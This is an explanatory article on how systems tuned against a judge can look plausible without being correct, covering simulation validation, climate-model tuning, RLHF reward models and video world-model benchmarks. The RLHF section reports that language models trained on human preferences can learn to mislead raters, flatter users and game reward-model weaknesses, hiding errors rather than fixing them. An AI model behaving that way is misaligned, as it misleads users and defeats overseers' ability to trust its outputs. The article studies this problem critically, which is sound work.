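# Tuning AI systems until their outputs look plausible rather than correct

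## How an output can look right and be wrong

Many computer systems produce outputs that someone has to accept or reject before the system goes into use. A simulation of a factory produces waiting times. A generative model, which has learned from examples to make new text, images or video, produces a picture of a street. An agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, produces a piece of software. Developers of all three often run the system, look at the output, change a setting or some training data where something looks off, and repeat until the output looks right.

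An output is *plausible* if it seems right or realistic to someone who can't verify it. It is *correct* if it agrees with the fact, measurement, specification or real population that it should match. The *judge* is the person, trained model or program (such as a set of automatic tests) that accepts or rejects the output. An *independent check* is a test of correctness that wasn't used to adjust the system. Once a developer has adjusted a system to agree with a measurement, that measurement is no longer an independent check of the system, even though it is as accurate as before.

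An output can be correct without being perfect. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) says the real quantity should lie within some distance of the model's prediction, and that this distance depends on the model's intended use. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, says modellers should set the acceptable range before they start building, or very soon after. People who tune a system by looking at its outputs and adjusting it usually set no such range, and they stop when the person judging the outputs no longer objects.

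### Face validity, calibration and operational validity

Simulation builders met this problem early, because a simulation often stands in for an experiment that would be too costly or disruptive to run. In the least demanding test in their literature, *face validity*, people who know the system judge whether the model or its behaviour seems reasonable, without measuring anything. Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, describes a model that US Air Force analysts wanted of their personnel system. The modellers ran it under the existing personnel policy and showed the results to the analysts, who pointed out where it departed from the system as they perceived it. After several rounds of changes, the model appeared to follow current policy closely. Law counts this as a real improvement, and it probably was, but he also warns that anyone who knew exactly what output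 to expect would not need a model.

*Operational validity* is a stricter standard, which requires the model's output to be accurate enough for its purpose across the whole range of conditions in which people will use it. In another Air Force study from Law's tutorial, a test agency simulated nine months of a bomber wing's operations and got an availability of 0.873, meaning that the aircraft were ready to fly 87.3 percent of the time. The wing's records showed 0.9. The agency could have rejected the model on this evidence, but it accepted the gap because 0.873 still left enough bombers for the wing's missions. However, the comparison covered only the existing logistics policy, and the agency wanted to use the model to evaluate new ones. Sargent cautions that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another.

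A third test falls between these two. Modellers call it a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal for testing whether a machine can pass as human, and Law traces it to a 1980 paper by L. W. Schruben. Experts receive unlabelled data from the real system and from the model and try to tell them apart. In one case that Law describes, the experts compared two animations of freeway traffic, one from the simulation and one from data recorded by a camera on an aeroplane. The test is stronger than face validity because the experts compare the model with reality instead of with an expectation. But modellers also use the test to improve the model. If the experts can tell the two apart, they explain how, and the modellers revise the model using that explanation. After enough rounds the experts can't find a difference, whether the modellers have corrected the model's mechanism or only removed the features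 that gave it away.

Law calls a model *credible* if the decision-maker accepts it as correct, whether or not it is valid. An impressive 3-D animation can win acceptance for a model even when the model rests on wrong assumptions that the animation does not show. Law recalls a newly promoted operations manager at a candy packaging plant who saw an animation for the first time and declared, "That's my system!", though he knew nothing about the model behind it. Law says animation is good for showing that a model is *not* valid and for promoting credibility, but he does not list it as a way of showing that a model is valid.

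*Calibration* means adjusting a model to fit data. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes the usual situation in hydrology. The modeller knows the underground water levels fairly well and the properties of the rock poorly, and so adjusts the assumed properties until the model reproduces the water levels. More than one set of rock properties will do this. Two or more errors may also cancel each other out, often with no way for the modeller to know.

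Falling balls illustrate such compensating errors. The National Research Council uses a model of them with two adjustable numbers, the strength of gravity and a friction coefficient for the air. By the standard equation for air resistance, with a coefficient of 0.4, a baseball takes about 2.07 seconds to fall 20 metres. If a modeller leaves out air resistance, the model can still give 2.07 seconds if gravity is lowered from its true value of 9.81 metres per second squared to about 9.37. The model then gives the right time for a 20-metre fall, even though it omits air resistance and has the wrong value for gravity. For a 100-metre fall, it gives 4.62 seconds, but the ball takes about 5.06.

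The 20-metre drop could not expose the fault because the modeller had adjusted gravity to match that measurement. Data used to calibrate a model therefore cannot also validate it, though they can refute it if no setting of the adjustable numbers fits them. A fresh measurement helps only if it lies far enough from the old ones. Even from 40 metres, the faulty model is off by only 0.07 seconds, which is less than the typical timing error of 0.1 seconds that the Council assumes.

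The practical rule is to hold back some data from calibration for testing. Mazzotti and Vinci's *Validation, Verification, and Calibration* includes this rule in its definition of validation for ecological models, and TxDOT's *Calibration*, the Texas transport department's manual for traffic models, also requires it. The rule is easy to break without noticing. Oreskes and colleagues describe a common scheme in which hydrologists tune a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. The model usually does badly on the test, so the modellers tune it again, which makes the second half part of the calibration data. Sometimes there is no data to hold back. Guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that without an independent database, calibration and validation become a single task.

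Tuning away a mismatch can also destroy useful evidence. In *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent and Balci (2017) recall a doctoral student, Harold Anderson, who simulated an experimental IBM computer system. Validating the simulation revealed a programming error in the scheduling rule of the real machine's operating system. If the aim had been only to make the simulation's graphs match the real system's, adjusting the simulation would have been quicker.

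Oreskes and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and agreement with data never proves that the mechanism is right. Mazzotti and Vinci grant that this may hold in theory but answer that managers still have to know which models to rely on. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, avoids the dispute by using a weaker definition of validity, which is still enough to distinguish correct outputs from plausible ones. Under this definition, a model is valid if it meets performance requirements specified beforehand for a particular use.

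### Repair or concealment

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and the judge can see 150 of those errors. The developer then adjusts the system until the judge sees none. For simplicity, the judge never rejects a correct output and the adjustment introduces no new errors. If the adjustment fixes the 150 visible errors, 50 wrong outputs remain, but if it only hides them from the judge, all 200 remain. The judge approves every output in both cases, so approval doesn't show how many errors are left.

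| | Before adjustment | After repair | After concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the judge can see | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs the judge approves | 850 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs among those approved | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The judge finds no errors in either case, so its approval doesn't show whether the adjustment repaired errors or concealed them. Real adjustments will usually do some of each, leaving 50 errors plus however many they concealed. Here, an independent check of even 100 outputs drawn at random would show the difference, because about 5 would be wrong after repair and about 20 after concealment.

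The bottom row of the table is the judge's *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as correct. It rises to 100 percent even after a real repair, because the only errors left are those the judge could never detect. A rise therefore does not prove concealment. A fairer comparison includes only outputs that were wrong both before and after the adjustment. After repair there are 50 of these, and the judge accepted all of them from the start. After concealment there are 200, and the share the judge accepts has risen from 25 percent to 100 percent.

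Sargent and Balci call the risk of accepting an invalid model the *model user's risk* and the risk of rejecting a valid one the *model builder's risk*. The names are apt, since a needless rejection makes more work for the builder, while the user bears the consequences of a mistaken acceptance. Yet according to Sargent, the development team often decides whether its own model is valid. He prefers to leave the decision to the users or an independent third party.

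### Human preferences as the judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds the same loop into the training of language models, the systems behind chat assistants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) outlines the procedure. Developers collect people's evaluations of a set of outputs and train a second model to imitate those evaluations. Then they have the language model write answers, score each answer with the second model, and adjust the language model's internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. They repeat this last step many times, and nobody has to read the answers while it runs, which makes the method affordable.

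The second model is the *reward model*. It is often trained on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person preferred, and it learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether human raters approve of it, and what score it earns in training. RLHF directly raises only the score. Because the reward model is trained to match raters' preferences, it also picks up their weaknesses. Raters who are short of time may favour answers that are long or assertive, or that show *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), and the reward model will then tend to score such answers higher too. A person may spot and reject an answer that scores well only because of a quirk in the reward model, but will miss one that exploits a weakness the model shares with people.

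This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the invented example above, 94 percent of the outputs the judge approved were correct before any adjustment. After concealment, the figure is 80 percent, the same as a user would have got at the start by accepting every output without looking at it. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An adjustment that hides an error earns the same approval as one that fixes it, so tuning will tend to favor whichever is easier to find.

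### Why developers rely on plausibility

Developers still have good reasons to work this way. Looking at an output takes much less effort than checking it thoroughly. Sargent says the cost of validation rises ever faster as one demands more confidence, while each further gain in confidence is worth less to the user. For language models, Wen and colleagues note that the best available standard of correctness usually comes from experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.

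Looking at outputs also catches gross errors. The judge in the illustration finds three quarters of them, which makes the check worth keeping. Human judgement works especially well when people review the assumptions as well as the output. Law describes a meeting about a transportation model where experts went through the written assumptions one by one and found a significant percentage of them wrong before anyone had programmed the model.

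Often there is no ground truth to check against. A proposed factory does not exist yet, and nobody can say where a future naval battle will take place or what weapons the enemy will have. Sargent accepts that for systems nobody can observe, the main method left is to explore the model's behaviour and ask experts whether it is reasonable, and that very high confidence in such a model is usually out of reach. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) classifies validation as subjective or objective, and as external or internal, depending on whether it draws on something outside the model. Human judgement is subjective and external, while a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the results change, is objective and internal. A statistical test comparing outputs with real-world data is objective and external, and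 it is also independent if the developers have not already tuned the model to those data.

How much to trust a plausible output therefore depends on what the developers adjusted, who or what judged the output, which errors that judge could not detect, and what independent checks, if any, were done afterwards and what they found.

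## Climate models adjusted to match the observed temperature record

Climate modelling is the best-documented precedent in conventional simulation for this kind of tuning. A global climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and steps physical equations forward in time. It is not AI, because scientists write the equations themselves instead of training a system on examples. But they also adjust the model until its output matches the known record of global temperature since the 19th century, and then have to judge how strongly the match supports the model. A model can match the record even if it contains errors that cancel out, like those in the falling-ball model.

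### What modellers adjust

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) explains where the adjustable parameters in climate models come from. A global model's grid points are usually 25 to 300 kilometres apart. Many clouds and rising columns of warm air are much smaller than that, so modellers add simplified formulas for their average effect in each grid cell. These formulas contain parameters such as the speed at which ice crystals fall or the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. Many of the parameters don't correspond to anything that can be measured directly.

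Modellers mainly tune a model's energy balance. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and sends nearly all of it back to space. Changing a model's balance by one watt per square metre typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but that figure is uncertain by several watts, so modellers can move the balance by a watt without contradicting observations. For example, if they make ice crystals fall faster, the model has less ice cloud, absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat.

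Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 reported adjusting parameters to get properties they wanted. The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70 percent, and global mean surface temperature for 26 percent. Centres most often adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals (65 percent did so frequently), followed by convection and cloud cover (52 percent each). All of them agreed at least somewhat that tuning was justified, but they were attending a meeting on tuning, so they were not a random sample.

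Modellers disagreed about whether to tune to the warming of the 20th century. It was a very important or decisive target for 35 percent, while 30 percent would not consider it at all during development. Some want to keep the temperature record as an independent check, and others think it too valuable to leave out. Hourdin and colleagues doubt that anyone can be sure they have left it out. A modeller who knows the observed warming can influence the result just by ceasing to adjust a sensitive parameter once the match is good.

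### How errors cancel in the past and come apart later

Two quantities largely determine how much a model warms. *Climate sensitivity*, S, is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Radiative forcing*, F, is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences impose on the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases raise it. Aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, lower it on the whole, because they reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7, the value that Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution*, use. This gives a rough formula:

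warming = S × F / 3.7

The formula ignores the delay while the ocean warms up. Here it is applied to two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (S) | 2.0 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Forcing to date (F) | 2.4 | 1.07 |
| Warming to date | 1.3 °C | 1.3 °C |
| Warming when F reaches 3.7 | 2.0 °C | 4.5 °C |

We can't use the total warming to date to choose between these two models, and both may be wrong. A planet with a sensitivity of 3 °C and a forcing of 1.6 W/m² would also have warmed by 1.3 °C.

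Models with different climate sensitivities can match the same warming if their forcings differ, even after allowing for heat taken up by the ocean. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, subtracts this heat uptake, about 0.7 watts per square metre, from the forcing. To reproduce the 0.7 °C of warming that Knutti takes as observed, a model with a sensitivity of 2 °C needs a total forcing of about 2.0 watts per square metre, and one with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C needs about 1.3.

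Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that more sensitive models tended to have less total forcing from human activity, which differed by a factor of two across models. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. Offsetting errors in sensitivity and aerosol cooling stop cancelling later because global aerosol cooling roughly levelled off after the 1970s, and clean-air rules make further growth unlikely, while greenhouse gases keep accumulating. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, found that models generally reproduced past temperatures well "but for different reasons in each model". They concluded that skill at reproducing the 20th century is not a usable basis for weighting the models' projections.

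Knutti found a weaker correlation between sensitivity and forcing, about −0.5, in the next generation of models. Knutti thought that this was unlikely to be chance, and that modellers had plausibly chosen formulas and forcing data partly by how well the results agreed with observations. Only 7 of the 23 models included even the first of two ways in which aerosols alter clouds, yet the 23 as a group matched the temperature record. When Knutti reduced the forcing in a simpler model by one watt per square metre, its 20th-century warming fell to about half of what was observed. So either the missing cloud effects were small, which Knutti thought more likely, or part of the agreement with the record was spurious. In Knutti's simulations, a correlation of this size narrowed the spread of warming by only about 20 percent, and removing it would not have changed the uncertainty of long-term projections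 much.

### A model tuned openly

Researchers usually have to infer from finished models that they were tuned to match observed temperatures. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how its authors did this deliberately. An earlier model from their group at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany had a climate sensitivity of about 3.5 °C and simulated more warming than was observed in the 20th century. The developers then found programming errors in how it handled clouds and conserved energy. The corrected version had a sensitivity of about 7 °C, because low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, disappeared quickly as the model warmed.

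Fixing real errors had therefore made the match with observed temperatures worse. Hourdin and colleagues describe this as a common hazard, because earlier tuning has often compensated for the error being fixed. The Max Planck team would not put the errors back and had no adjustable aerosol cooling to offset the extra warming, so they decided to lower the model's climate sensitivity to about 3 °C.

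Measuring sensitivity the standard way took weeks or months, so the team used a shortcut that could be done overnight. They ran the atmosphere on its own, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, and compared the two energy balances. The most effective control was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air, which they first raised tenfold. With more mixing, the clouds left more moisture higher up, and gains in cloud there offset losses lower down. Later changes pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5 °C, and the team had to compromise between sensitivity, Arctic sea ice and rainfall over tropical land. The final sensitivity was about 2.8 °C, or 2.77 °C according to the institute's fuller description, *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2 (MPI-ESM1.2)*.

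The tuned model tracks the observed long-term warming very well, both in the average of 100 runs and in that of 10 runs with updated forcing data. Because the team tuned the model to achieve this match, it is evidence only that the tuning worked. Some of the change probably corrected a real flaw, since separate studies had already linked mixing in low clouds to climate sensitivity, and raising the mixing rate did not damage other parts of the model. But the team did not constrain the individual cloud effects, so these may differ from independent estimates. The team based the 3 °C target on its collective experience in 2014 and says the choice did not rest on any deep analysis.

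Mauritsen and Roeckner also used a much simpler model to test what would have happened if they had kept the 7 °C sensitivity and offset it with aerosols. The higher sensitivity alone produced about 0.5 °C too much warming. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming, but left temperatures too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Modellers can therefore still detect some compensating errors if they compare both the timing and the total amount of warming with the temperature record.

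### The case for disclosed tuning

Climate models need tuning because they otherwise drift away from the observed climate. A usable simulation needs an energy balance accurate to within a few tenths of a watt per square metre, but calculating radiation less often than at every time step, a common way to save computing time, can introduce errors of several watts. Tuning can compensate for such errors. Hourdin and colleagues accept that this will hide some faults, and call the compensation "probably unavoidable and desirable for current models".

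Critics argued in 2007 that the close agreement among models gave a false sense of certainty. Knutti answered that past warming should count as a constraint on the models, just as researchers routinely fit simpler models to observations. This is a good answer as long as nobody also counts the agreement as confirmation. The evidence for human-caused warming doesn't depend on matching the total warming. Studies of the cause compare patterns across regions and over time, and let the size of each influence vary. Natural influences fail to explain the observed pattern even when researchers scale up their effects.

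Outsiders can avoid counting a match twice only if they know what the modellers tuned to. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which coordinates simulations from centres around the world, did not require centres to describe their tuning in its fifth round, CMIP5. Hourdin and colleagues suggested that many modellers regarded tuning as tinkering, unworthy of a scientific paper, or feared that admitting to it would help people who dispute climate projections. Hourdin and colleagues recommended that in the next round, CMIP6, each centre say whether it had used the 20th-century trend and report any parameter it had pushed to its limits. They also suggested publishing two versions of the same model that differ only in their tuning.

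Disclosing how a model was tuned shows which comparisons no longer count as tests, but finding the remaining errors takes other data. For example, the CM3 model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States warmed too little over the 20th century because its aerosol cooling was strong. After the model was final, researchers tried lowering the droplet size at which cloud water turns to rain. The warming became more realistic, but the new size was smaller than observations support. The temperature record alone would therefore have favored the version with the less realistic droplet size. Prehistoric climates, such as the last ice age, offer another check, because a model with the wrong climate sensitivity may fail to reproduce them even if it matches the 20th century.

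Disclosure, however, covers only the models that centres release. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that older collections contain fewer highly sensitive models than they would expect if development were random. They suggest that centres may have discarded some, as they themselves did with the 7 °C version, but they can't tell how common this is.

### Newer models and automatic tuning

Forster, Andrews and colleagues found no significant relationship between climate sensitivity and forcing in the CMIP5 models (*Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, 2013). Some models had a large forcing and warmed too much, which is evidence against systematic tuning to the temperature record.

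*Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (Wang, Soden and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in CMIP6. Across 30 models, those whose clouds amplified warming more also had stronger cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds. One effect accounted for 60 percent of the variation in the other across all 30 models, 83 percent among the 15 that best matched past warming, and 17 percent among the rest. Wang and colleagues took the difference between the two groups as a possible sign of tuning. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because any group of models selected for matching the same total will show a trade-off, as the formula above implies, whether or not anyone tuned them. The link across all 30 is harder to dismiss, although Knutti had pointed out years earlier that sensitivity and aerosol cooling could be connected physically, since both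 depend partly on how a model represents clouds and rain.

The compensation is imperfect, whatever its origin. Flynn and Mauritsen put the average sensitivity at 3.7 °C in CMIP6 (range 1.8 to 5.5 °C), up from 3.2 °C in CMIP5. Yet the newer models were on average colder than the observations from about 1940 and came close to them only in the early 21st century, most likely because their aerosol cooling was too strong. *Suppressed Late‐20th Century Warming in CMIP6 Models Explained by Forcing* (Smith, 2021) also describes a cool late 20th century followed by present-day warming that is about right on average. Someone checking only the most recent temperature would miss the problem. Winton and colleagues (2020) reached a similar diagnosis for GFDL's CM4.0. Its overall warming agrees with observations, but they argue that it responds too strongly to greenhouse gases and that an excessive response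 to aerosols and land use hid this until recent decades.

The difference in warming between the hemispheres provides another check. Most aerosol pollution was in the Northern Hemisphere, so strong aerosol cooling should hold back warming there more than in the south. Wang and colleagues compared the nine models with the strongest cloud amplification and the nine with the weakest. Both groups roughly reproduced the global average, but between 1950 and 2000 the strong group got the contrast between the hemispheres wrong, while the weak group came much closer.

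Modellers can also use a program to search for good settings. Some programs minimise the difference between a model's output and chosen observations, and others estimate which settings are probable given the uncertainties. Climate models are slow to run, so researchers often train an *emulator*, a statistical model that learns from a limited set of runs to predict the results of others. One team built an emulator for a British climate model, HadCM3, from just 16 of its runs plus many runs of a coarser version that needs less computing power. Hourdin, Rio and colleagues, in *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models*, point to a December 2025 thesis on taking tuning from theory to practice.

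Automation makes the procedure easier to repeat, but people still choose the target. Hourdin and colleagues warn that a program may improve a handful of scores while worsening physical behaviour that those scores don't measure, and that trusting it blindly could be riskier than tuning by hand. One method, *history matching*, reduces this danger by ruling out settings that clearly conflict with observations and keeping all the others, rather than looking for a single best one. If total warming were the only observation used, it would keep both of the invented models above, and the projection would range from 2.0 to 4.5 °C.

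## Generated video used to simulate the physical world

A video generator learns from a huge number of recordings to generate video from a picture or a written description. Any physics in its output comes from patterns in that footage, not from hand-written equations of motion like those in a climate model. Researchers call a generator a *world model* if it predicts how a scene will develop from a starting image or an action. Many hope world models can replace conventional simulators, especially for robots.

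World models are attractive mainly because they could save time and labor on real robots. A robot's *policy* is the program that chooses its movements. Testing a policy on a real robot takes up the robot's time, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three jobs that a world model could take over: producing training examples for policies, standing in for the real world when developers test a policy, and planning a robot's movements by predicting a future that a second program converts into actions.

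Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, surveyed 200 works on world models and concluded that the models still fall well short of conventional simulators. Objects appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different results at different times. They attribute this to the models sampling from the visual patterns in their training data instead of solving physical laws. Users also have little to check except the picture. A conventional simulator can report where a cup is and how fast it is moving, but only 6 of the 163 papers that presented a world model offered a way to query the state of objects or their physical parameters while the model was running.

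### Scores for appearance

Most scores for generated video measure how it looks. WorldArena includes many of the common ones. One program rates each frame for sharpness, noise and overexposure, and another rates lighting and colour. Others test whether the motion is smooth, or compare each frame with the first and previous frames to see whether the objects and background stay the same. Researchers also compare the statistics of a set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones, as they do for still images.

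A video can do well on all of these and still show something impossible. *Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that passes gracefully through a table. To catch such errors, researchers ask people or a vision-language model (an AI model that accepts both images and text) whether the events look physically right. This checks face validity, and the judge still has only the video as evidence.

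### Physics-IQ

Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Saman Motamed and colleagues, compares generated video with recordings of what really happened. The researchers filmed 66 scenarios involving solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. In one, a tennis ball hits a rubber duck, and in another, a teapot turns in front of a mirror. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A generator typically receives a written description and either the first three seconds of footage or just the frame at the three-second mark, and must generate the remaining five seconds.

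Four measures compare the result with the real recording:

- where movement occurs
- where and when it occurs
- where and how much of it occurs
- how far the individual pixels differ

The first three measure overlap. For location, overlap is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where either does. Two real takes of the same experiment never overlap perfectly, so the benchmark uses the match between them as its standard. If a generated video overlaps the real one by 0.3 and the two real takes overlap by 0.6, the generator scores 50 percent on that measure. A score of 100 percent would mean the generated videos differ from the real ones only as much as two real takes differ from each other.

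The project's page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, gave a best score of 29.5 percent in early 2025, for VideoPoet when it received several frames of the real video. Given a single image, VideoPoet scored 20.3 percent. Models tended to do better on fluids than on solids. The researchers found that visual realism and physical understanding were largely uncorrelated across models, and concluded that "visual realism does not imply physical understanding". Even so, in side-by-side comparisons that Motamed (2026) reports, people's choices broadly agreed with the Physics-IQ ranking, particularly where the models differed a lot in quality.

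Scores soon rose. Google DeepMind's leaderboard for the project lists the model Magi-1 at 56.0 percent in April 2025, again with several frames as input. By then other developers were using the benchmark to guide their work, which made its accuracy more important.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark and corrected 57.6 percent of its test samples. About a third of the written descriptions were unclear, and some were wrong. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when the brush was rotating and the platform was not. Other descriptions left out something the outcome depended on, such as the speed of a ball. In about 30 percent of the videos, the measures also picked up movement unrelated to the experiment, so a generator could lose marks for failing to predict it.

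A check that is independent of the system under test can still contain errors, and correcting them in this one changed which models looked best. Rädsch and colleagues tested six generators under the old and new procedures. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so about 11 of the 15 pairs of models kept their order and 4 swapped. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Clearer descriptions helped every model except Wan 2.2, and removing the stray movement lowered every score, Wan 2.2's the most, which suggests that part of its earlier lead had nothing to do with physics.

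Scores on the corrected benchmark have since risen too. O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, list these results from November 2026:

| System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan 2.2 (14 billion parameters) | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 large, best of eight videos | 54.7 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro, best of eight videos | 54.7 |
| FLUX 3 large | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion parameters) alone | 32.2 |

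In K2V, a language model plans how the scene should develop over five seconds and prompts an image editor to draw the important moments one at a time. The language model checks each picture and can have it redrawn before accepting it. The video generator, which K2V does not retrain, then fills in the motion between the accepted pictures. This method adjusts an output until a judge approves of it, and results in the comparison with real recordings improved from 32.2 to 55.0. The planning probably accounts for some of the gain, but in this case approval by an AI judge coincided with closer agreement with reality.

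### From video to robot movements

Physics-IQ measures whether a generated video resembles a real one. Zhao and colleagues asked whether a robot could use it. Their test, published in June 2026, covers 101 tasks in a robot simulator, from closing a drawer to jobs with several stages, and works as follows:

1. A generator receives a picture of the scene and a written task, and produces a video of a robot arm doing the task.
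2. A tracking program follows points on the robot's gripper and on the object from frame to frame.
3. Another program estimates how far each point is from the camera, which turns the flat movement into a path through three-dimensional space.
4. The software works out when the gripper should open and close from how the gripper and object move relative to each other. Notes on the type of task tell it how many times to expect this.
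5. A simulated robot arm follows the path in a physics simulator, with small corrections if it strays, and the simulator determines whether the arm completed the task.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models in eleven variants. One of them, Cosmos Policy, produces robot actions itself, so it does not need the conversion. SeedDance 2.0 had the best overall success rate at 16.5 percent, followed by Kling 3.0 at 14.6 percent and Wan 2.7 at 13.6 percent. LTX 2.3 came last at 3.9 percent. Only Kling 3.0 completed any of the tasks with several stages.

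Two vision-language models also rated the videos for physical plausibility. Across the eleven variants, their average ratings had almost no linear correlation with task success (−0.03). They ranked LTX 2.3 first for plausibility.

Zhao and colleagues' tables contradict their claim that human ratings confirm the same pattern. Four people rated the videos from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how plausible the physics looked and how well they expected the movement to work when executed. The figures below are new calculations from the published overall averages for each variant, except for the −0.03, which is in the paper.

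| Rating | Correlation with task success, 11 variants | Without LTX 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges, physical plausibility | −0.03 | 0.54 |
| People, physical plausibility | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| AI judges, adherence to the task | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| People, adherence to the task | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| People, expected execution result | 0.88 | 0.86 |

People's ratings correlated with success, and their answers about execution correlated closely with it. SeedDance 2.0, which had the highest success rate, was also the general-purpose generator that people found most physically plausible. The correlations change little without the two variants of Cosmos Policy, at 0.01 for the AI judges' plausibility ratings, 0.71 for people's plausibility ratings, and 0.92 for people's answers about expected execution.

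The right-hand column shows how much the comparison depends on one model, LTX 2.3. AI judges ranked it first for plausibility, while people ranked it last, as did the simulator. Without it, AI judges and people do about equally well on plausibility, so the evidence that people judge it better comes mostly from one large mistake by the AI judges. Their instructions may have contributed to the mistake. They saw six still frames from each video and had to give a score of 1 or 2 if they noticed any anomaly. Their average scores for the eleven variants fell between 1.9 and 2.4, which left little room to separate good from bad, while people's ranged from 1.5 to 4.3.

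Eleven points is also a very small sample. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.64, and from about 0.59 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.88. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because five of the eleven variants are versions of two models. Judging from the published averages, most generators seem to have received only 50 to 60 human ratings each.

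The wording of the question also seems to matter. People gave Cosmos Policy with its default cameras the highest plausibility rating, 4.25 out of 5, but only 2.08 for adherence to the task, and it succeeded 10.2 percent of the time. A robot can move believably without doing what it was told. When people had to predict the result of the movement, their answers came closer to what the simulator tested.

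In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained Wan 2.2 further on robot videos from the same simulator, leaving out the test tasks. After 7,000 training steps, people's average rating for physical plausibility rose from 2.55 to 2.90, and their rating for the stability of the robot's appearance rose from 3.07 to 3.56. The extra training also brought the arm's path closer to a correct one, but the task success rate stayed at 4.4 percent.

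Success in the simulator is also an imperfect measure of a video's correctness. When Zhao and colleagues put videos of successful robot runs through the same procedure, the robot completed only 60.4 percent of the tasks. It completed 98.1 percent when they replaced the estimated distances from the camera with the true ones, so errors in the estimated distances made more than a third of correct videos fail. On tasks with two or more objects, correct videos led to success only 38.1 percent of the time.

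A success rate of 16.5 percent should therefore be compared with a ceiling of about 60 percent, not 100. Zhao and colleagues argue that comparing general-purpose generators is still fair because the same bottleneck affects them all. But it may not affect them equally. The researchers adapted the depth program using videos rendered in the simulator, so it could work better on generated videos that look like those renderings.

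### Good-looking videos and useful ones

Two other benchmarks measure how well world models perform when used for a task. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses them for planning. A software agent proposes several plans, and the world model predicts what the agent would see under each. Another component scores the predictions. The agent then carries out all or the first part of the highest-scoring plan and repeats the process from its new view.

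In one of the four tasks, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. An agent built on a vision-language model succeeded 50.3 percent of the time without a world model, and 58.3 percent with predictions from Wan 2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. With predictions from SVD, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, the agent succeeded 61.0 percent of the time after Zhang and colleagues had trained SVD on examples of actions and the views that followed them.

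Zhang and colleagues scored visual quality with two programs trained to match human preferences, and found that high quality did not guarantee success. Controllability, which they measured by comparing the view the model predicted with the view the agent got after acting, predicted success better. This is not very surprising, because controllability is close to a measure of correctness. The pattern has exceptions. The highest success rate on this task, 64.8 percent, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that took its instructions only as text and had no extra training.

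World models helped less when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best one raised the vision-language model agent's success rate from 44.5 to 46.5 percent, or four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. But when a much weaker policy proposed the movements, the same world model raised success from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, so imperfect predictions can evidently help a planner reject bad proposals.

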